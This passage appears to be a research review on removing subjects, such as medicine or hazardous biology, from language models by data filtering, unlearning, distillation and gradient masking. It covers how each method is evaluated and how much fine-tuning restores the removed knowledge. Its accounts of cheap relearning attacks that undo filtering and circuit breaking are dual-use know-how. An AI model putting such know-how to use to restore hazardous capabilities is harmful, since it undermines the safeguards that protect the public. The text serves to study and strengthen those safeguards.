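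In their best-known experiment, they gave five famous cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. No training document identified the labelled city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one, so that no single statement revealed much, and they added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorised figures. When asked, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

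When the team put up to 200 of the same statements into the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on them, and did not let it reason step by step, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned model therefore apparently made the inference during training, where nobody could observe it, rather than when it was asked the question. Results on other tasks were similar but weaker. Models fine-tuned on single pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function that produced them, even an unusual one such as adding 883. Models fine-tuned on individual coin flips assigned more probability to a bias of 0.8 when the true bias was 0.8 than when it was 0.7. Telling these two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The results were unreliable for more complicated functions and for mixtures of two functions.

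Later experiments have found the same ability in other forms. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, describe work in which models fine-tuned to pick risky options then called themselves risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to interpret examples they see later.

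How much this matters for filtering depends on what the model has to infer. GPT-3.5 already knew Paris, its country, its food and its position on the map. The training data lacked only the link between Paris and a number. A filter that removes a subject would remove the equivalent of everything GPT-3.5 knew about Paris, and the model would have to infer it from related material. These experiments don't test that. They show that a model can work out which familiar thing fits many scattered pieces of evidence, when the evidence is dense and the training data contains little else.

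Treutlein and colleagues made much the same point in 2024 about their own work, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this where it mattered for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and today's models are several generations newer. Inference across documents is probably a minor source of leftover knowledge in the small filtered models that researchers have studied, but it could be a major one in a much more capable model.

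### Filtering medicine by document and by token

Rathi and Radford's study is the most detailed evidence on how leftover knowledge changes with the filter and with model size. They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more training text for larger models. They used educational web pages because even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. EleutherAI chose a mixture rich in science for the same reason.

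They labelled individual tokens using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens with weaker activation also counted, so the label covers all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the corpus.

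They compared three ways of using the labels. *Document filtering* drops any document that a separate classifier marks as medical. *Loss masking* keeps the medical tokens in the input but skips them when adjusting the parameters, so the model isn't trained to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't receive it as input either.

The main measure is the *compute slowdown*. A model's *loss* on medical text indicates how badly it predicts that text, so a higher loss means less knowledge. Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret because, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues explain in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. Both teams therefore convert the loss into the amount of computation an unfiltered model would need to reach it.

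Suppose that unfiltered models reach the following (invented) losses on medical text:

| Training compute (units) | Medical loss of unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a medical loss of 3.1. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 100 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 100 = 10. If the filtered model's loss were 3.5, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10 units, the slowdown would be 100.

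For the largest models, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. If the compute for a training run grows with the square of the number of parameters, as it does when training text and model size grow in proportion, then the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the model trained with token removal roughly as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

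By the same conversion, the smallest unfiltered model in the series, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. The 7,000-fold slowdown is well outside that range, so it seems to come from extending the fitted line past the smallest model measured. The slowdown from token removal is clearly at least in the hundreds, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What the exams do not show

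After extra training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, one from Indian entrance tests and one from the US licensing exam. Without that training, they also scored around chance in a cloze format. Their scores on other subjects did not drop, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

Exam scores barely differed between the filters, although the slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. By those scores alone, the models trained with document filtering and token removal both know almost no medicine. Open questions showed a clearer difference. Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Anthropic's Claude grade the answers. Models trained with token filtering were correct at most a tenth as often as the baseline, while document filtering reduced correct answers much less.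 Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the document-filtered model mentioned chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery. The model trained with token removal recommended regular "lung cleaning" and keeping the lungs out of the sun.

### How much do labelling errors matter?

Rathi and Radford also deliberately made their filter less accurate. They took the labels from their best token classifier, which disagrees with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and randomly flipped some of them between medical and harmless. Flipping one label in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels.

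The slowdown fell steeply with the first errors and then levelled off, so a small increase in errors did a lot of harm to a good filter and hardly any to a bad one. This would be expected if models learn efficiently from a few examples, because the first medical passages that get past the filter would teach the model the most. The last few points of a classifier's accuracy may therefore matter more than all the earlier ones. Random flips are a simplification, however, because a real classifier makes its mistakes in particular places, such as an unusual dialect or a subfield missing from its training examples. Such a gap could leave almost all the text on one topic in the training data even if the average error rate is low.

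A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing tokens, so that the filter catches nearly all the medical text along with plenty of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried this with models of increasing size and found that it worked better for the larger ones, because enough harmless text remained for them to learn other subjects well. The aggressive filters still made every model somewhat worse overall.

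Labels also differ in how well they survive being coarse. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on the output of a weak one outperformed its teacher, whereas a strong document classifier did worse than its teacher. Timing matters as well: starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. (Shilov and colleagues use gradient masking, which confines a subject to chosen parameters and should tolerate labelling errors better.)

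### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Filtered models still encode whether a text is medical. Rathi and Radford trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to separate medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the baseline, and the gap closed as the models grew.

The filtered models' ability to recognise medical text is probably not leftover medical knowledge. Small models trained with token filtering did much worse than the baseline at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models distinguish text they have trained on from text they have not, so medicine stands out because it is unfamiliar, much as a person who reads no Hungarian can often pick out the Hungarian page in a pile. A clear "medical" signal inside a model is therefore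 not proof of medical knowledge.

This ability is useful because a developer may want the model to decline questions on the removed subject. After training on example refusals, the model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the baseline and refused ordinary questions no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

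### Do larger models recover more, or fall further behind?

There is evidence both that filtering gets weaker as models grow and that it gets stronger. Larger models learn more from each example, so the same few missed documents should teach them more. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues saw leaks mainly in the largest historical models, GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5, and label errors had a steep initial effect. But Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from both document and token filtering increased with model size, so filtering appears to get stronger.

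These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the slowdown is a comparison with an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose that the unfiltered model's medical loss falls with compute C as C^(−a), and the filtered model's loss as C^(−b), where b is smaller than a. Rathi and Radford report this pattern, with a flatter curve for the filtered models. The compute that an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one then grows as C^(b/a), and so

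> slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, raising compute by a factor of 100 raises the slowdown by a factor of 10, so filtering looks ten times stronger. But the filtered model now matches an unfiltered model with ten times as much compute as before, so it has also learned more medicine. As long as b is above zero, larger filtered models know more about the subject than smaller ones, even as they fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

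The slowdown is useful for comparing filtering with other safeguards, but someone worried about misuse will care about how much knowledge the model has. For them, a thirtyfold slowdown may not be reassuring. A very large model slowed down that much has as much knowledge of the subject as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of its compute, which can still be capable.

The formula also assumes that both curves stay straight (on logarithmic axes) far beyond the sizes tested. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, because a sufficiently capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples or from material that a search tool retrieves. Inference across documents would have the same effect. It hardly shows up in small models, so we can't tell from a trend measured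 on them when it begins to matter. Their data on further training are mild evidence for U-shaped scaling, since larger models needed less medical fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with the baseline.

Medicine may also be an easy case. It is a large field with its own vocabulary, and the document filter could remove nearly a fifth of the corpus. A hazardous subject is narrower and closer to permitted science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from experiments so far that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic, and leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It also cites a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open model, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. That is the only case in the review near the size of widely used models.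 But OpenAI did not say how much data it removed, so the failure could be due to the model's size, a weak filter or the subject.

Rathi and Radford held the filter constant and varied the model's size for medicine, but nobody has published the same experiment for a hazardous subject. Even their largest model is only about a sixtieth the size of the larger gpt-oss model.

### A family of retrained models

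Retraining without a subject can produce different models, depending on how the data is filtered. Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model and their largest model trained with token removal have the same size, corpus and forget domain, and either could serve as the model that never learned medicine. But the document-filtered model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, while the token-removal model does only as well as one of 22 million. An unlearned model that still listed the standard treatments for lung cancer would match the document-filtered model but fail badly if the token-removal model were the standard.

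The threshold adds another range of choices, since they tried settings that removed anywhere from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The retrained model also depends on how the subject is defined, how good the labels are, when in training filtering starts and how large the model is. Almost none of these choices arise for one patient's record, because everyone agrees on what to delete. But a developer who picks a filter for a whole subject also decides how much an unlearned model may still know about it.

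## Can a model be made to know less than one that never saw the documents?

Several methods push a model's score on a subject below that of a filtered model. The low score may mean that the parameters lack the knowledge, or that they still hold it but the model no longer uses it. Further training helps to tell these apart, because a model recovers hidden knowledge faster than it learns missing knowledge. Most methods applied after pretraining only hide the knowledge. A few methods that act during pretraining have produced small models that are harder to re-teach than a filtered model, but it is unclear whether those models know less or just learn the subject more slowly.

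### Low scores that do not last

EleutherAI compared its filtered models with *circuit breaking*, a technique for altering a finished model. The developer collects texts on the unwanted subject and a second set of harmless texts, then trains a small addition to the model's parameters. The addition scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted texts by pushing its internal activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, while keeping its activity on the harmless texts mostly as it was.

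On the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, models with circuit breaking scored lower than models trained on filtered data, which kept half to two thirds of the baseline's advantage over guessing. By that score alone, the models with circuit breaking knew less than models trained without the documents. But the filtered models scored lower on the cloze test. The two methods had similarly small effects on general ability.

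EleutherAI then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed subject. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the filtered models gained nothing from the same articles, the circuit-broken models must have still held the knowledge before fine-tuning. Adding a second technique to circuit breaking, which trains the model while disturbing its internal activity, did not prevent the recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned by three other methods also regained forgotten content after harmless fine-tuning.

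### Testing for hidden facts

A test from 2024 looks for hidden knowledge without needing a retrained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact if the resulting parameters would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained model's parameters and U the unlearning method. The condition is

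> I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, no method could extract the answer from the parameters. The condition concerns a fact and not a document, so a model retrained without one document would violate it if another document stated the same fact.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They choose independent facts, so that knowing some does not help anyone guess the others, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, any recovered accuracy must come from information still in the parameters. The test works because unlearning usually hides all the facts in the same way, so training that uncovers some tends to uncover the others.

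They tested three methods, mainly on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the team behind WMDP introduced, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The main result is a *recovery rate*:

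> recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For knowledge from pretraining, unlearned models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy with every method that left general ability largely intact. This rate includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions before unlearning and recovers 88% of that, it scores 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model keeps (52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 79%, of its above-chance accuracy, which is still most of the knowledge.

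The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one such set of facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach the model invented facts by fine-tuning. A method that erases an invented author may only hide a subject that the model learned in pretraining.

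Deeb and Roger also built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hid some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on the ones it was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the other hidden ones back to 83%.

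Passing the test doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because uncovering one fact wouldn't help uncover another. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure a skill such as programming. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still applies it to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and compares methods at nearly equal accuracy before retraining, because a rise from 30% to 50% is hard to compare with a rise from 40% to 50%.

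### Relearning speed as a second yardstick

For a whole subject, researchers more often measure how much further training a model needs to regain what it lost. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in a similar way, by how much effort he saved when he relearned a list of syllables. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses the same measure of "savings" to look for traces of a first language in speech models that had since switched to another.

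Let T(m) be the number of tokens on the removed subject that model m needs before it predicts text on that subject as well as the unfiltered baseline does. The filtered model gives the natural comparison:

> relearning ratio = T(unlearned model) / T(filtered model)

A ratio well below 1 indicates that the unlearned model kept knowledge the filtered model lacks, while a ratio above 1 means the unlearned model is harder to re-teach than the filtered one.

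Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so it is unclear whether recovery after a given number of steps means the information was hidden or absent. Comparing against the filtered model answers much of this objection but requires a second pretraining run. Another of their objections is harder to answer: some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower, so a model can have a high ratio while keeping all its knowledge. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses slow relearning as a training goal, which makes it weak evidence that a model trained this way has lost the knowledge.

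Results also depend on what the model has to forget. *UNO* (2025) removed one kind of image from image generators, trained them briefly on the removed images, and compared them with retrained generators given the same training. Every unlearned generator recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities' faces.

### How long does filtering last?

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers from the WMDP collection. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Existing safeguards of that kind usually fail within several hundred steps, while EleutherAI reports that its filtered models withstood the whole run. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 10,000 steps, so the two accounts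 differ on whether the filtered models had caught up by the end.

Either way, the effort is small compared with pretraining. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion on which EleutherAI trained each model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if suitable texts were already available. EleutherAI accepts that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. It expects the real obstacle to be a shortage of good data. Nobody has measured how much a model would learn for a given amount of effort spent collecting such data.

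This durability may be specific to knowledge. EleutherAI also tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. A model needs particular documents to learn a technical fact, but it can learn rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any corpus.

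Maiwald and colleagues found something similar with protein models trained without viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. This took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller models. Fine-tuning on non-viral data alone closed between a third and two thirds of the gap on one task. EleutherAI's filtered models gained nothing from Wikipedia, but those articles had little to do with the removed subject, and data on a related subject may help more.

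In the protein study, larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. However, Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. If the number of fine-tuning tokens needed stays about the same while pretraining grows, the share falls. Glarou and Jaggi saw this in their medical models. After filtering alone, a model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens to recover, and one with 1.03 billion parameters needed 0.10 million, although its pretraining was about nine times longer.

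### Copying the filtered model's behaviour

If the filtered model is the target, a developer might train the original model to imitate it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this under ideal conditions. The researchers pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English text alone. Because they chose the languages themselves, they could filter out the Korean almost perfectly.

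They then trained the bilingual model to give the same output probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random starting parameters to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The three models behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must come from the parameters the bilingual model started with. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, gave the same result.

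This exposes a weakness in approximate unlearning, whose definition lets researchers compare either the models' parameters or their outputs. Models with matching outputs can still differ greatly in what their parameters contain. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares models' internal representations with those of many retrained models and finds that information about the forget set can likewise remain recoverable after the outputs look right.

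The control experiment also suggested a remedy. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student starts from random parameters, it picks up what the teacher does and very little of what the teacher hides. So a developer can unlearn a subject by an ordinary, shallow method and then distil the result into a fresh model. That costs about as much as a new training run. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces the cost by resetting the student only partly:

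> new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until its general ability returns. A larger α makes the removal more robust, but the repair takes more compute.

On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting of UNDO matched but did not exceed the robustness of perfect filtering, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

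The evidence is weaker outside synthetic tasks. When Lee, Foote and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and tested it on WMDP, the model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance and MMLU performance. The team attributes the weaker result to too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus, against 20% to 35% on the synthetic tasks. Nobody has a version of Gemma 2 pretrained without the hazardous material, so UNDO can't be compared with filtering in the case where the comparison would matter most.

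### Going beyond the filter during pretraining

A filtered model still learns from whatever the filter missed, so another method might remove more. EleutherAI first tried teaching models falsehoods. It had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the WMDP biology papers with subtle errors in one version and drastic errors in another, then mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the subject in later fine-tuning, but EleutherAI found no convincing improvement over filtering. The false documents often raised scores on the test, and EleutherAI suspects that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit hints in the answer options.

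*Selective gradient masking* deals with documents that the filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, and documents labelled with that subject change only the reserved part. The developer turns the reserved part off for some documents known to be harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. All remaining documents train the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

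This method tolerates labelling errors because the reserved part soon specialises in the subject, so unlabelled documents on that subject mostly change the reserved part too. The team tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million.

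The team then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. A weak filter dropped articles classified as biology, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. The method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. By this measure, masking removed more knowledge of biology than retraining without the labelled articles, presumably because it also removed much of the biology learned from other articles. The team doesn't expect the method to outperform a perfect filter.

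Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, adds active suppression to filtering. They removed the most strongly medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical part of the removed text. For each finished model, they searched for the fine-tuning procedure that restored its medical knowledge with the fewest tokens.

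The table gives the number of tokens on the removed subject that each model needed to match its unfiltered baseline.

| Experiment | Model | Tokens to recover | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering*, biology, 254 million parameters | Unfiltered, then RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| | Weak filter | 85 million | 0.92 |
| | Strict filter | 92 million | 1 |
| | Gradient masking | 92 million | 1 |
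| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | Document filter | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| | Token filter | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| | Document filter with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 |

The token counts are not comparable between the two experiments, which used different subjects, corpora and fine-tuning procedures, but the ratios within each experiment are informative. An unfiltered model treated with RMU was about seven times easier to re-teach than a strictly filtered one. Gradient masking made a model as hard to re-teach as strict filtering did, while preserving more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Suppression during pretraining made models harder to re-teach than filtering did, by 3 times at 113 million parameters and 20 times at 1.03 billion.

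Even so, every model in the medical experiment recovered. Suppression multiplied the training needed for recovery by 20, but the 2.09 million tokens required are still only 0.010% of the model's pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi also caution that their results cover only medicine, in models of up to about a billion parameters.

A ratio of 20 does not show that the suppressed model knows 20 times less. A model that knew nothing about the subject would still need some training to learn it, and no model can know less than that. If suppression makes recovery slower than it would be for such a model, it has created an obstacle to learning. The token filter removes many of the scattered medical fragments that a document filter leaves in, yet it only doubled the training needed for recovery. The remaining factor of about nine therefore probably reflects an obstacle more than missing knowledge, though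 this is a rough inference because the token filter makes mistakes too. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question open and suggest studying the models' internal representations to settle it.

### Knowledge in the prompt

None of these methods stops a model from using information it is given. EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biology papers, but like the baseline, they did well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts the same for gradient masking. A model that has lost knowledge of a subject can still read English and follow an argument, and with a search tool it could look up what its training left out.

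Roger makes the same point about removal in general in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). Removing facts from a model can't stop it from learning them again from its prompt or working them out. He expects this limitation to grow as models improve, so removal would help least with the most capable ones.

The gap matters less when the information is easy to find. EleutherAI notes that if a search tool can find it, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. The gap can even be useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

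Circuit breaking limits a model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt. In EleutherAI's tests, circuit-broken models often failed questions even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination tested withstood fine-tuning when the model was also given the relevant text.

### Success or damage?

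A model that does worse than the filtered one may have lost more than the developer intended. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) calls this over-unlearning and looks for it in the retained knowledge closest to the forget set. An average over all retained knowledge can hide losses there. If the forget set covers medicine, the obvious place to look is biology.

An experiment by Glarou and Jaggi shows that a poor result on the removed subject can be misleading. Training algorithms keep running statistics of past updates, and DETER normally keeps one set for ordinary training and another for suppression. When the two shared a set, the smallest model's medical loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered baseline, compared with 0.47 with separate sets. But its biology loss was 25.60 above the baseline, compared with 0.57. It was also no harder to re-teach, needing 1.62 times as many tokens as a model trained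 with filtering alone, compared with 1.66 times with separate sets.

Those losses are too high for ignorance alone to explain. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss more than 25 above the baseline means the model gave the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. In the experiments with shared statistics, nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

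Damaging a model's other knowledge does not guarantee that the targeted knowledge is removed either. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%. After the model was retrained on some of the dates it was supposed to forget, its accuracy on the others was still high.

Slow relearning can be a sign of damage too, because a generally weaker model may learn everything more slowly. The gradient masking paper checked for this by stopping the training of filtered models early, so that their general ability matched the masked model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered along the same path as the weakly filtered one. Some of its extra resistance may therefore come from being a slightly worse model overall.

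Fast relearning is also disputed as evidence that a model kept the knowledge. In the discussion under Roger's essay, a reader suggested that a perfect tool for removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of exactly the right shape. A few related texts could then make everything "fall into place", even though the model had kept none of the knowledge. Roger doubted that this made his test too strict, because someone trying to misuse the model might also be able to restore the knowledge with a little fine-tuning.

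The best evidence that suppression can succeed comes from the largest model in Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment. They measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, relative to the unfiltered baseline. Suppression raised this loss by 4.09 on medical questions, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone, and by 0.59 on biology questions, compared with 0.44. The suppressed model's loss on ordinary web text was only 0.03 higher than the filtered model's. Most of the additional harm was therefore to medicine, the intended subject, and the model was also much harder to re-teach.

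Circuit breaking is harder to classify. It can leave a model unable to answer a question about a biology abstract in its prompt, which the filtered model can still do. A developer worried about misuse would see this as added protection, while a student who wants help with the abstract would see it as a fault.

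## Should the retrained model be the standard when the aim is to remove a subject?

Whether a circuit-broken model's extra failures count as success depends on what the developer wanted. The retrained model is a decisive standard if the aim was to undo the influence of certain documents, but a much weaker one if the aim was to remove a subject. Most researchers who have written about the question accept this, but they disagree about whether removing a subject should be called "unlearning" and what a developer who wants to remove one should aim for.

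### A narrow meaning for "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want "machine unlearning" to mean only removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with success measured against the retrained model. They call this dataset-defined deletion. Making a model refuse dangerous requests or keep quiet about a public figure is also called unlearning, but they class such goals as policy-defined, because somebody has to decide what the model may say. They would call the methods for those goals suppression, obfuscation, editing or alignment.

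A developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Similarly, a request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. Retraining can't settle these choices, because they depend on what the developer wants. Once the developer has fixed a forget set, however, the right behaviour is a matter of fact, and retraining would reveal it.

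The definition applies to skills as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on worked mathematics solutions, taken without permission from another company's model, and later has to unlearn them. The solutions made the model better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without them lacks that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too, not just refuse to repeat the solutions. If the retrained model is just as good at mathematics, the unlearned model should keep the skill.

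This rule gives an odd result for a hazardous subject. Suppose EleutherAI's filter defines the forget set, so that its filtered models serve as the retrained models. Those models scored between 34% and 37% on the robust multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Bio. By the rule, an unlearned model that scores 25%, the chance level, has lost knowledge that it ought to have kept. Yoon and colleagues would not apply the rule here, because they class WMDP as a test of suppressed capability, not of unlearning. Their position is consistent, but it leaves the developer without a target. They say they are not trying to judge which objective is preferable.

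### Cost, invented answers and leftover knowledge

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model twice, but Yoon and colleagues argue that a definition can be correct even when checking it is impractical. When retraining isn't feasible, they ask researchers either to name a substitute and say what it approximates, or to make a weaker claim. The substitutes they suggest are repeating only the fine-tuning, retraining at a smaller scale, and returning to the last copy of the model saved before training on the forget set began.

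That reply works much less well for a subject than for data added late in training. Biology text appears throughout pretraining, so repeating only the fine-tuning would not remove what the model learned from it, and no useful checkpoint predates it. The only remaining substitute is a smaller model trained without the subject, which is what EleutherAI built. But Rathi and Radford found that filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject as both grow, so a small pair of models is an uncertain guide to what a large filtered model would still know.

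A second complaint is that retrained models make things up. When TOFU's reference model was asked about an author who wasn't in its training data, it invented a book title. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning doesn't guarantee truthful answers, and that a model without the relevant evidence should be expected to invent them. They judge an unlearned model by whether it behaves as the retrained one would. Made-up answers about a fictitious author do no harm, but they matter more in medicine, where one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models recommended "lung cleaning" for cancer. Yoon and colleagues' position would allow a developer to add refusals, as long as these are treated as a separate step defined by policy. So the complaint doesn't count against using the retrained model to test whether the data's influence is gone, though it does count against releasing such a model as it stands.

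The hardest objection for defenders of the retraining standard is that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forgotten material, because copies, paraphrases or independent accounts remain in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues accept this and don't consider it a failure. They argue that if the information is in the retain set, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to answer "using authorized data".

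The argument depends on the word "authorized". In privacy and copyright cases, people object to the use of a particular source, such as a record used without consent or a novel used without a licence. The same information is acceptable from a source that nobody objects to. In safety cases, people object to the knowledge itself, whether the model learned it from a journal article or a forum post. The reply is therefore sound for the privacy and copyright cases that gave rise to the standard, but not for removing a hazardous subject.

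Some people would accept a model that doesn't answer questions about the subject. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the only worry is what users see, but not when the influence of the training data itself must be removed or when someone may modify the model. Bogen and colleagues suspect that, in many cases, the interested parties care mainly about controlling outputs. Much depends on who holds the parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests for fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it. In EleutherAI's tests, fine-tuning on a few Wikipedia articles was enough to bring back knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden.

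### Too few documents or too many

Bogen and colleagues also object that retraining removes only information the developer can find in particular documents, while much of what a model knows is a pattern learned across many of them. They call this latent information and see no guarantee that deleting documents will remove it. A forget set for a concept will therefore be either too narrow, leaving the model other ways to learn the concept, or too broad, removing material that nobody wanted to lose.

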